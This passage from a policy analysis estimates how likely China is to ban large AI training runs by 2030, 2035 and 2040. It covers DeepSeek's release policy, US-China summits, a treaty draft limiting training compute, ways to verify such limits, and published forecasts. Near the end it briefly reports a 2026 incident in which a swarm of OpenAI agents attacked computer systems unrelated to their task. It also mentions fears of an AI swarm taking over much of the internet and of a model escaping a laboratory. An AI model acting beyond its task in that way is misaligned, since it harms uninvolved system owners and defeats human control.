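| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

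If the best open-weight model solved 60 out of 100 tasks on a hacking test and the best closed model solved 85, a new DeepSeek model that solved 55 would be L1, one that solved 70 would be L2, and one that solved 88 would be L3. (DeepSeek actually relies on expert judgement, not fixed scores.) If DeepSeek then published the weights of the model that solved 70, its next model could solve 69 and still be L1. The lowest tier therefore expands as open models improve, whether or not defences have improved.

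DeepSeek's policy is about releasing models. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Published accounts of the policy do not mention stopping a training run, and none of its three tiers depends on how much compute DeepSeek used.

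*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January for similar reasons. These pauses by American companies are short and voluntary, but they make it harder for Chinese officials to claim that no serious company would pause training. They also give Chinese developers a chance to catch up, which is a reason for Beijing not to do the same.

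DeepSeek's policy may still matter for a future ban because an ethics committee enforces it. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Regulators who wanted companies to get approval for large training runs could start by extending the ethics reviews that such committees already carry out. But a committee of a company's own staff would be unlikely to refuse the company's most important project, so a real limit would need an outside regulator.

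### Is Beijing racing towards general AI?

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, or mainly want to spread useful AI through the economy. The answer affects how much those leaders would give up by banning large training runs.

Chan takes the second view, and told Congress that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology that will strengthen many industries. Chan said they put more weight on efficiency, adoption and robots than on reaching AGI. Spending is consistent with this. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" and concludes that the Skeptic has the better case, because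 there is little sign that senior officials expect AGI soon and there is no central crash programme to build it.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues instead that wide use of AI and frontier research support each other, and that the Party wants both. It traces the goal of general intelligence from the national AI plan of 2017, through research institutes and local programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai, to the AI Plus plan of August 2025. CSET's earlier *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found enough work on technologies that might lead to AGI to conclude that China's ambition to build it was genuine.

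Jamestown is right that Beijing has not chosen between the two goals, but its evidence for a race is fairly indirect. By Jamestown's account, Xi called for frontier breakthroughs in speeches in 2018 and 2025 but did not mention AGI. The State Council's targets for 2027 and 2030 measure how many people and businesses use AI, not how capable it is. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also refer to general-purpose models like those that already exist. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian cites an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai and recommends asking who is using the term and what they mean by it before deciding whether China takes AGI seriously.

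Company leaders' aims are clearer than the government's. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and said that the ultimate goal is superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, on building a system that acts in the world and learns from the results. It also says that DeepSeek is far from the only Chinese laboratory with such aims. So the companies that a ban would stop appear more committed to AGI than the government is.

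If Chan is right, Beijing would lose relatively little from a cap, because most of what it wants from AI does not depend on the very largest models. But leaders who do not expect AGI soon also have little reason to fear it, so they would probably not impose a cap unless an accident changed their minds or they could get something in return. If Jamestown is right, Beijing would lose an enormous amount by stopping and would refuse to do so alone. Leaders who believed AGI was close might also take loss of control much more seriously, and they could act on both beliefs by barring private companies from the largest runs and moving the work into a state-controlled programme. Under either view, Beijing seems unlikely to choose a general ban in the next few years.

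Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the Party tends to favour growth when it feels technologically weak and to reassert control when it feels strong. In the past this has mostly meant control over content and companies, so the pattern is only a loose guide to limits on training. But it suggests that a cap is more likely once Chinese developers have caught up and have plenty of good chips. That is also when a cap would begin to stop runs that they could otherwise carry out.

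## Could an agreement with the United States lead to a ban?

Rivalry with the United States is Beijing's best reason to refuse a cap on training runs, and an agreement that bound both countries would largely remove that reason. The two governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026 and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither appears to have published anything suggesting they discussed a limit on training.

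### The three summits of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the trip mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the leaders had also agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought Washington would learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities from such talks. Beijing could see that as a reason to say little in them.

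On 20 September, days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump then said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the same meeting, so Trump was probably overstating how far the two agreed.

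The two governments described the outcome in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not mean that the two sides are negotiating over superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By 17 November the governments had still not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

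Before the third summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would help if they later wanted to set a capability limit, but a government can test models before release without restricting how developers train them.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more than those from September. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese version, in which Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It does not mention any agreed guardrails.

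Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the regional summit the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

Bessent gave a third version on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). President Biden and Xi made a similar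 agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises concern how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep them while training models of any size.

The leaders may have discussed training limits in private. But Trump publicly rejected much weaker rules, and China has not asked for a cap. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says China has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, so the United States is left to propose many of the topics. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

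### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more effort into a forum of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and the NPC Standing Committee ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026. Chinese officials say its purpose is to share the benefits of AI, particularly with developing countries, and to coordinate rules and technical standards. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

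An international organisation can bind its members only as far as they have agreed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual countries, and the ban on most countries acquiring nuclear weapons comes from a separate treaty. Xinhua's announcement of the November vote does not mention a power to limit training. Members could negotiate a cap later, but without the United States it would restrict China and not its main competitor. The organisation is more likely to contribute by agreeing on how to count training compute or report incidents, which a later treaty could use.

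### A treaty with two compute thresholds

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published one of the most detailed proposals for such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict training, with a technical body to check that members comply.

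Besides forbidding runs above 10^24 FLOP, the draft would make developers report each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, with its code and an estimate of its compute. The technical body could then monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if it saw dangerous abilities. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, so that developers could not simply keep improving them.

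Suppose a Shanghai hospital group wants a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, to summarise medical records. Training it would take 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the group must report the run but can go ahead if the technical body does not object. DeepSeek could not train V3 again, because the run would reach the limit after about 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of what V3 used.

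Enforcement would rely mainly on controlling chips. Members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals but many companies and universities. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory and could demand access to suspicious sites. People could keep using existing models, but members would ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or compliance harder to verify. Members could respond to serious violations with force as a last resort.

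MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. It also expects better training methods to weaken the limits over time, so the draft lets the technical body revise them and restricts research as well as computing power.

### What China would have to do at home

The NPC Standing Committee would probably ratify the treaty, as it did the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization. Beijing would then need domestic rules to impose the limits on companies, and those rules would be an official ban.

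Officials would next have to find the chips. A cluster of about 20 Huawei Ascend 910Cs would exceed the threshold, and that many fit in two or three servers. The search would therefore have to cover city computing centres, university departments and the armed forces, as well as the giant sites in Inner Mongolia. Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips would be unlikely to declare them without an amnesty. Huawei and its suppliers would have to open their production records to foreigners while the United States is trying to hold back that production.

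Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes another obstacle, the number of agencies in both countries with some authority over AI. In China, the security ministries, the military and civilian regulators all have a say, while in the United States no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation. A leader could resolve this by putting one agency in charge. Otherwise, several ministries might each have a reason to refuse inspectors entry to a data centre.

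China has accepted intrusive inspections before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, wrote domestic regulations to carry it out, and has since hosted hundreds of international inspections, many of them at ordinary chemical plants. However, no country has used the convention's procedure for demanding a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. An AI treaty would depend much more on such inspections, because a few racks of chips are easier to move and hide than a chemical factory.

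### Why each side would doubt the other

PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the obstacle. Their suspicions have some basis.

The United States would worry that China could train models on hidden clusters. At the speeds assumed earlier, about 370 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is roughly one in every 7,500 of the AI chips China is thought to have, and they would draw only about half a megawatt. Smugglers had brought in an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and if officials failed to find just 1% of them, those chips could finish such a run in five days. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to verify, because China would have to hide about 37,000 H100s to complete a run of that size in 90 days.

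Beijing would worry more about what would happen if the deal collapsed. The largest American training run used an estimated 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The Colossus 2 site in Tennessee could repeat it in about five months, while China's Bayin Ulanqab site would need more than three and a half years. Even if both countries fully honoured the pause, the United States could complete large runs much sooner after it ended. China could narrow the gap by continuing to build data centres during the pause, but Washington would take that as evidence that Beijing was preparing to break the agreement.

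A cap could also preserve an American lead. If both sides stopped training but kept their existing models, American companies could go on selling systems that Chinese companies were forbidden to match. Beijing might insist that the Americans withdraw those systems, which any American president would find extremely hard to accept. Chinese officials would also have good reason to ask whether the next president would keep a promise on training, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and, in 2018, took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran.

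### How inspectors could check

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify a limit on training, and most plans combine them.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Chips missing from sales or factory records | Usable now, with gaps left by smuggling |
| Satellites and power data | Large undeclared sites | In use, but poor at finding small clusters |
| On-site inspections | The number, type and wiring of chips | Possible within months if both sides allow access |
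| Rerunning part of a job | Whether the chips did the declared work | Prototypes |
| Monitoring built into chips | Where chips are and how owners use them | Location checks exist, but secure monitoring of use is probably years away |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Usable now, but hard to arrange in China |

Rerunning part of a training run is the least familiar method. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, and of the data and code. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the model, but the developer cannot change the files later without changing the fingerprints. Inspectors then pick a short stretch of the run at random, load the copy saved at the start of that stretch onto a computer that both countries trust, and repeat the calculation. If the result matches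 the next saved copy, the developer probably described that stretch honestly.

Two chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so inspectors have to decide how close a match must be. The developer would also have to reveal model parameters and data to the trusted computer, which must not leak them. The method tests only chips that inspectors know about, so an accurate record from a declared cluster in Hangzhou would not reveal an undeclared one in Guizhou.

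Monitoring built into chips has a political problem as well as a technical one. Beijing has already objected to alleged security risks in Nvidia's H20 and would be unlikely to welcome American chips that transmitted information about their use. Washington would be just as unlikely to trust reports from Huawei's chips. Separate monitoring devices, designed jointly and attached to both countries' chips, might be more acceptable, but engineers would first have to build them and let each side try to defeat their security.

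*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, based on chips, attached devices and people. It concludes that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale training, but that some of the technology does not exist yet or needs much more testing. A rough limit of 10^26 FLOP or higher, enforced by counting chips and visiting large sites, seems achievable sooner than MIRI's limit of 10^24.

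People may be the most valuable source of evidence about a secret training run, because it needs engineers as well as chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Such evaluators could also notice an undeclared run. In China, an engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors might be accused of revealing state secrets, so the treaty would need a legal exemption that engineers had reason to trust.

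### A joint cap

A joint cap could give Beijing a limit on American models, which it cannot get alone. It could also appeal to American developers who are afraid to stop first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. His September essay proposed slowing development without halting training. Several senior Chinese scientists have also called for limits, so negotiators would find some support in both countries.

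Choosing the level of a cap would be difficult. The table assumes that the largest run is 5 × 10^27 FLOP in the United States and about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in China, and that both would grow fivefold a year without a cap.

| Joint cap | Effect on American developers | Effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Future runs 50 times smaller | Binding in about nine months |
| 10^27 FLOP | Future runs five times smaller | Binding in about two years |
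| 10^28 FLOP | Binding in about five months | Binding in about three and a half years |

A cap at 10^27 would suit China well. Chinese developers could keep increasing the size of their training runs for two years, while American developers would have to shrink their largest runs, though they would keep their existing models. The United States would probably want a higher cap, or one tied to limits on Chinese chip production. If the two countries agreed on 10^28, China would officially have a ban, but it would not stop any Chinese run until about 2030.

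The main reasons to doubt that a joint cap will come soon are political. At Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress AI, and three days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to computing power. A formal treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate. Trump could sign a weaker executive agreement, but a successor could drop it just as easily. The prospects may improve after Trump's term ends in January 2029, particularly if officials have gained some practice working together through the incident channel and the dialogue.

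### A Chinese cap offered first

China could announce its own cap and invite the United States to follow. While chips are scarce, a promise not to exceed 10^27 FLOP in any training run before 2029 would probably restrict Chinese developers very little, and it would let China present itself as the responsible power while Trump opposed global rules. China could also word the promise so that it lapsed if the United States did not reciprocate within a year.

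China has accepted a similar limit before. It carried out a nuclear test on 29 July 1996, announced that it would stop testing from the next day, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. But by then it had finished the tests it wanted, and other nuclear powers had already stopped. The AI equivalent would be to cap training after Chinese developers had caught up, which is much less likely in the next few years.

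The Soviet Union fared worse when it stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. Washington kept testing and questioned Soviet motives, and Moscow resumed in February 1987. Washington could treat a Chinese cap the same way, arguing that China was cheating or was giving up only what it lacked the chips to do. Even parallel promises by both governments would be hard to verify and enforce, as an older commentary in China-US Focus points out. A unilateral cap would also leave Beijing unable to offer the same cap later in return for relief from export controls.

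### Parallel caps after a serious accident

After a frightening enough accident, both governments might stop large training runs at home without signing an agreement. Each could use emergency powers to set its own limit, perhaps after a call through the incident channel. This would avoid years of negotiation, and each leader could present the decision as protecting the public rather than conceding to the other country. China suspended approvals for new nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident without waiting for other countries to act.

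The accident would have to be much worse than those so far. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and neither government limited training in response. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

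A serious accident could also push the two countries further apart. If an American model shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese officials might at first suspect a deliberate attack, and Washington might be slow to admit that it had lost control of the model. The incident channel could help if officials had already agreed what to report and somebody answered. Otherwise, Beijing might decide it needed more powerful models to defend itself.

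Parallel caps would also be fragile. Suppose both countries suspended runs above 10^26 FLOP and, four months later, American satellites detected heavy activity at a large Chinese cluster. The cluster might be serving customers rather than training a model, but without inspectors Washington could not be sure, and American companies would press to restart. The two governments would have to turn their emergency orders into limits they could verify while memories of the accident were fresh and before either side decided the other was cheating.

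## How likely is a ban by 2030, 2035 and 2040?

China probably won't ban large training runs by 2040. A reasonable estimate of the chance of a ban, official or unofficial, is about 6% by the end of 2030, 13% by the end of 2035 and 18% by the end of 2040. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of exactly this event, so these figures are judgements based on forecasts of related events and on Beijing's reasons for and against a ban. They could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

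### The 2025 deadline

At the end of 2025, no published Chinese rule stopped developers from training models above a set size. A question that asked whether China would ban large runs by 2025 therefore resolves No, at least for an official ban.

An unofficial ban is almost as unlikely. In September 2025 Alibaba announced Qwen3-Max, which probably took three to seven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so the largest known Chinese runs were still growing. Reporters uncovered private instructions to AI companies that year, but these concerned Nvidia chips. Anyone who knew of a secret cap has since had another eleven months to disclose it. The chance that a secret cap existed at a size Chinese developers could then reach is probably below 1%. This estimate does not cover a cap at a much larger size.

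The closest forecasting question about China with that deadline was the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025). It also covered measures that restrict the use of AI, so a Yes would have been weak evidence of limits on training.

### Published forecasts

The *Long list of AI questions*, compiled around September 2023 for forecasters, includes the question of whether the Chinese government will "(officially or unofficially) ban training runs over a certain size" by 2025, 2028, 2033 or 2040. It gives no probability and marks the question as impossible to resolve with a reasonable amount of effort. That assessment seems right for an unofficial ban but too pessimistic for an official one.

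The most closely related numerical forecasts are on the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines its users' predictions, and its page *Forecasting AI Futures* collects several questions about treaties. Manifold users bet play money, and the most relevant market there is *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*.

| Event | Site and date | Forecasters | Probability |
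|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Beijing "reach a formal agreement to limit frontier AI training or deployment" by the end of 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 118 | 7% |
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
| Both are party to "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" | Metaculus, October 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
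| Both have signed such a treaty | Metaculus, October 2025 | 26 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 |
| "international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033" | Manifold, March 2026 | 9 | 23% |
| "US Compute Capacity Restrictions before 2050?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 106 | 39.9% |

Most of these events could happen without a Chinese ban. An agreement that limited only deployment would satisfy the November 2025 wording, and a treaty that only monitored development would satisfy the treaty questions. The Manifold market requires binding limits and real enforcement, but it would also resolve Yes if an American-led coalition adopted a moratorium and threatened countries that refused to join, which could include China. If Beijing banned large runs by itself, the ban would not count towards any question in the table.

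The forecasts with fewer participants are also unstable. In January 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty by 2030 and 71% by 2040. Nine months later, those figures had fallen to 26% and 50%. In April 2026, 13 traders on Manifold gave a 71% chance that the media would report a Chinese training run above 10^26 FLOP before 2027. With less than a month left, no such report appears to have been published.

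Expert surveys have covered related subjects but do not give a probability for a ban. In May and June 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The question left out China and concerned release rather than training, and some panellists argued that governments typically regulate deployment and use. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 70% of foreign policy experts thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change by 2035. The experts saw a US–China agreement as the most likely way to get binding rules, though more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented. These answers are a reason to take accidents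 and agreements more seriously than ordinary lawmaking as possible routes to a ban.

### How a yearly chance adds up

A small chance each year becomes a substantial one over 14 years. If the chance of a ban is p in every year without one, the chance of at least one ban in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance | By end of 2030 (4 years) | By end of 2035 (9 years) | By end of 2040 (14 years) |
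|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| 2% | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| 3% | 11% | 24% | 35% |

Somebody who thinks a ban very unlikely in any given year can therefore still give it a one-in-four chance by 2040. It matters a great deal whether the annual chance is 1% or 3%, but it will take a long time to find out which is closer. An analyst who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the 3% rate a probability of about 45% after ten years without a ban.

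The yearly chance of a ban is probably lowest in 2027 and 2028, when good chips will still be scarce and President Trump, who opposes strong AI regulation, will still be in office. It may rise around 2029 and 2030. If China's largest runs grow fivefold a year from 3 × 10^25 FLOP, they will reach nearly 4 × 10^27 by late 2029, large enough that a cap could stop some of them. Later the chance may fall again, as better methods make the size of a run a poorer guide to what a model can do and as more of the economy depends on large models. A bad accident would push the chance up sharply for a year or two. Beijing could act within days, as it did after Fukushima, but governments often never act if they haven't done so before public fear fades.

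### Four routes to a ban

The estimates below are judgements, not results from a model. Each gives a middle figure and a plausible range. A ban counts if it takes effect by the end of the year shown, even if Beijing later lifts it, but a halt of a few days at one company does not count.

| Route | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | 1% (0.5–2%) | 3% (1–6%) | 4% (2–8%) |
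| Unpublished instruction | 2% (1–4%) | 3% (1–6%) | 4% (2–8%) |
| Reaction to an accident | 2% (1–4%) | 5% (2–9%) | 7% (3–13%) |
| International agreement | 2% (1–4%) | 5% (2–9%) | 8% (3–15%) |
| Any route, allowing for overlap | 6% (3–12%) | 13% (6–25%) | 18% (9–35%) |

The probability of a ban through domestic law is low because Beijing has shown no clear wish to cap training for its own sake. Its plans for an AI law emphasize development, and no bill has had a first reading. The probability rises over time mainly because a future law might require permission for some kinds of AI development, which officials could refuse.

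An unpublished instruction would be much easier to give, since only a handful of companies would need to hear it. The 2% for 2030 includes the roughly 1% chance that such an order is already in force. Beijing would still need a motive, though. The most plausible one is saving scarce chips for favoured developers, and an order with that aim would usually allow the largest runs. Outsiders might never find out about a secret ban, so the chance that a forecasting question would resolve Yes is lower than the chance of a ban.

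Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are a starting point for estimating the chance of an accident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an exceptional record, gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031 and an even chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly 16–18% by 2031 and 31–35% by 2035. About 45% by 2040 would fit the same pattern.

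Most such events would not lead China to cap training. The panel mainly expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and Beijing could respond to either by restricting how people use AI instead. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which a wave of cyberattacks leaves Chinese officials torn between security and their ambitions for AI. If one event in eight led to a ban, the chance of a ban would be about 2% by 2031, 4% by 2035 and 6% by 2040. The later figures in the table are slightly higher because a model that escaped from a laboratory but was caught in time could frighten Beijing without doing much damage.

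In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance of such a treaty at 17% by 2030, 25% by 2035 and 42% by 2040. Assuming one in five such treaties would oblige China to stop training runs above some size, the estimated chance of a ban through an agreement is about 3% by 2030, 5% by 2035 and 8% by 2040.

The 2030 figure should be a little lower because the current talks are so modest. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts and warns against treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits on models. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and not to produce a single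 arms-control treaty.

American AI developers increasingly favour a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI development needs to slow down, and Elon Musk has also backed Amodei. But Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) says these appeals are motivated by a wish to keep control of the market. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Such a threat could persuade Beijing to negotiate, or it could confirm Global Times' suspicions about American motives.

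Adding up the four middle figures gives 23% by 2040, which would be correct only if no two routes ever led to a ban in the same future. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.93 × 0.92) ≈ 21%.

But the routes are likely to occur together. A terrible accident could lead to a treaty, which China would then carry out through a domestic law, and that single ban would be counted in three rows of the table. If the overlap were complete, so that the other routes worked only in futures that also had an agreement, the total would be just 8%. Partial overlap seems likely, so 18% is a reasonable compromise.

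The totals in the table match almost exactly a yearly chance of 1% in 2027 and 2028, 2% in 2029 and 2030, 1.5% from 2031 to 2035 and 1.2% after that. The Metaculus forecast for American restrictions on compute capacity is somewhat higher. It gives 39.9% by 2050, which implies about 27% by the end of 2040 if the chance is spread evenly over the years. Such restrictions cover more than a ban on large training runs, so the two estimates are not far apart.

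The chance that a ban will be in force on the last day of 2040 is below 18%, perhaps 10%, because China's earlier pauses in industries it wanted to keep lasted less than two years.

### What would change the estimate

Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month.

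If the AI Futures Project is right, Beijing will face its hardest decisions before 2030. More capable models would make both accidents and fear of losing control more likely, but falling behind the United States would also harm China more. The chance of a ban might then be 10% by 2030 and 20% by 2040. Fast progress would raise the 2040 estimate less than the 2030 one because it mostly brings the decision forward. If Erdil's date is closer to the truth, 4% and 15% seem more reasonable.

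Easing the chip shortage would have a smaller effect, because it would strengthen the case both for and against a cap. With plenty of chips, Chinese developers could do the runs that a cap is meant to stop, and Beijing would have less reason to fear that a joint cap would freeze an American lead. But China would also give up more under a cap. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, maintains that limited compute is what stops them from keeping up. If that is right and the shortage lasts through the 2030s, many officials may see no need for a cap, and the chance of one by 2040 might be 15%. If good chips are plentiful by 2029, it might be 20%.

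China is likely to have a new leader by 2040, when Xi Jinping would be 87. The Party is due to hold congresses in 2027, 2032 and 2037, and any of them could bring in a successor. A new leader might be more willing to trust Washington, which would make a ban more likely, or might want a technological triumph to secure their position, which would make one less likely. Because the direction is hard to predict, the main effect is to widen the estimated range for 2040.

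### Which threshold, and would a licence count?

A ban on all training runs above a given size also stops every larger run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP is at least as likely to be banned as one of 10^25 FLOP.

| The ban stops every run above | Effect on China's largest runs | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Would forbid runs like some already completed | 1% | 4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | Would bind in about nine months | 2% | 7% |
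| 10^28 FLOP | Would bind in about three and a half years | 5% | 13% |
| Some stated or implied size, however large | Might not bind for many years | 6% | 18% |

A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would force China's best developers to use less compute than they already do. Beijing would probably impose one only after a terrible accident or under a very strict treaty. A ban at 10^26 FLOP would be easier to accept today, and negotiators might well start near there. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva security institute GCSP, describes 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as a workable reference band for international rules, combined with tests of what a model can do.

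How restrictive a threshold is also depends on when the ban begins. In 2027, a cap at 10^28 would place almost no constraint on Chinese companies. But even if their largest runs grew only threefold a year, they would pass that size in early 2032, so imposing the same cap in 2035 would force companies to shrink those runs drastically. A later ban will therefore probably have a higher threshold, which is why the 2040 figure for 10^28 is well below the figure for a ban at any size.

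A rule requiring developers to get approval before very large runs is considerably more likely than a ban, perhaps 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Chinese scholars have drafted a permit system for risky AI development, and such a rule would let Beijing supervise large runs without giving them up. Under most versions, any major developer that passed the safety tests would probably get approval, so the rule would not count as a ban. Counting every licensing rule as a ban would more than double the 18% estimate for a ban by 2040.
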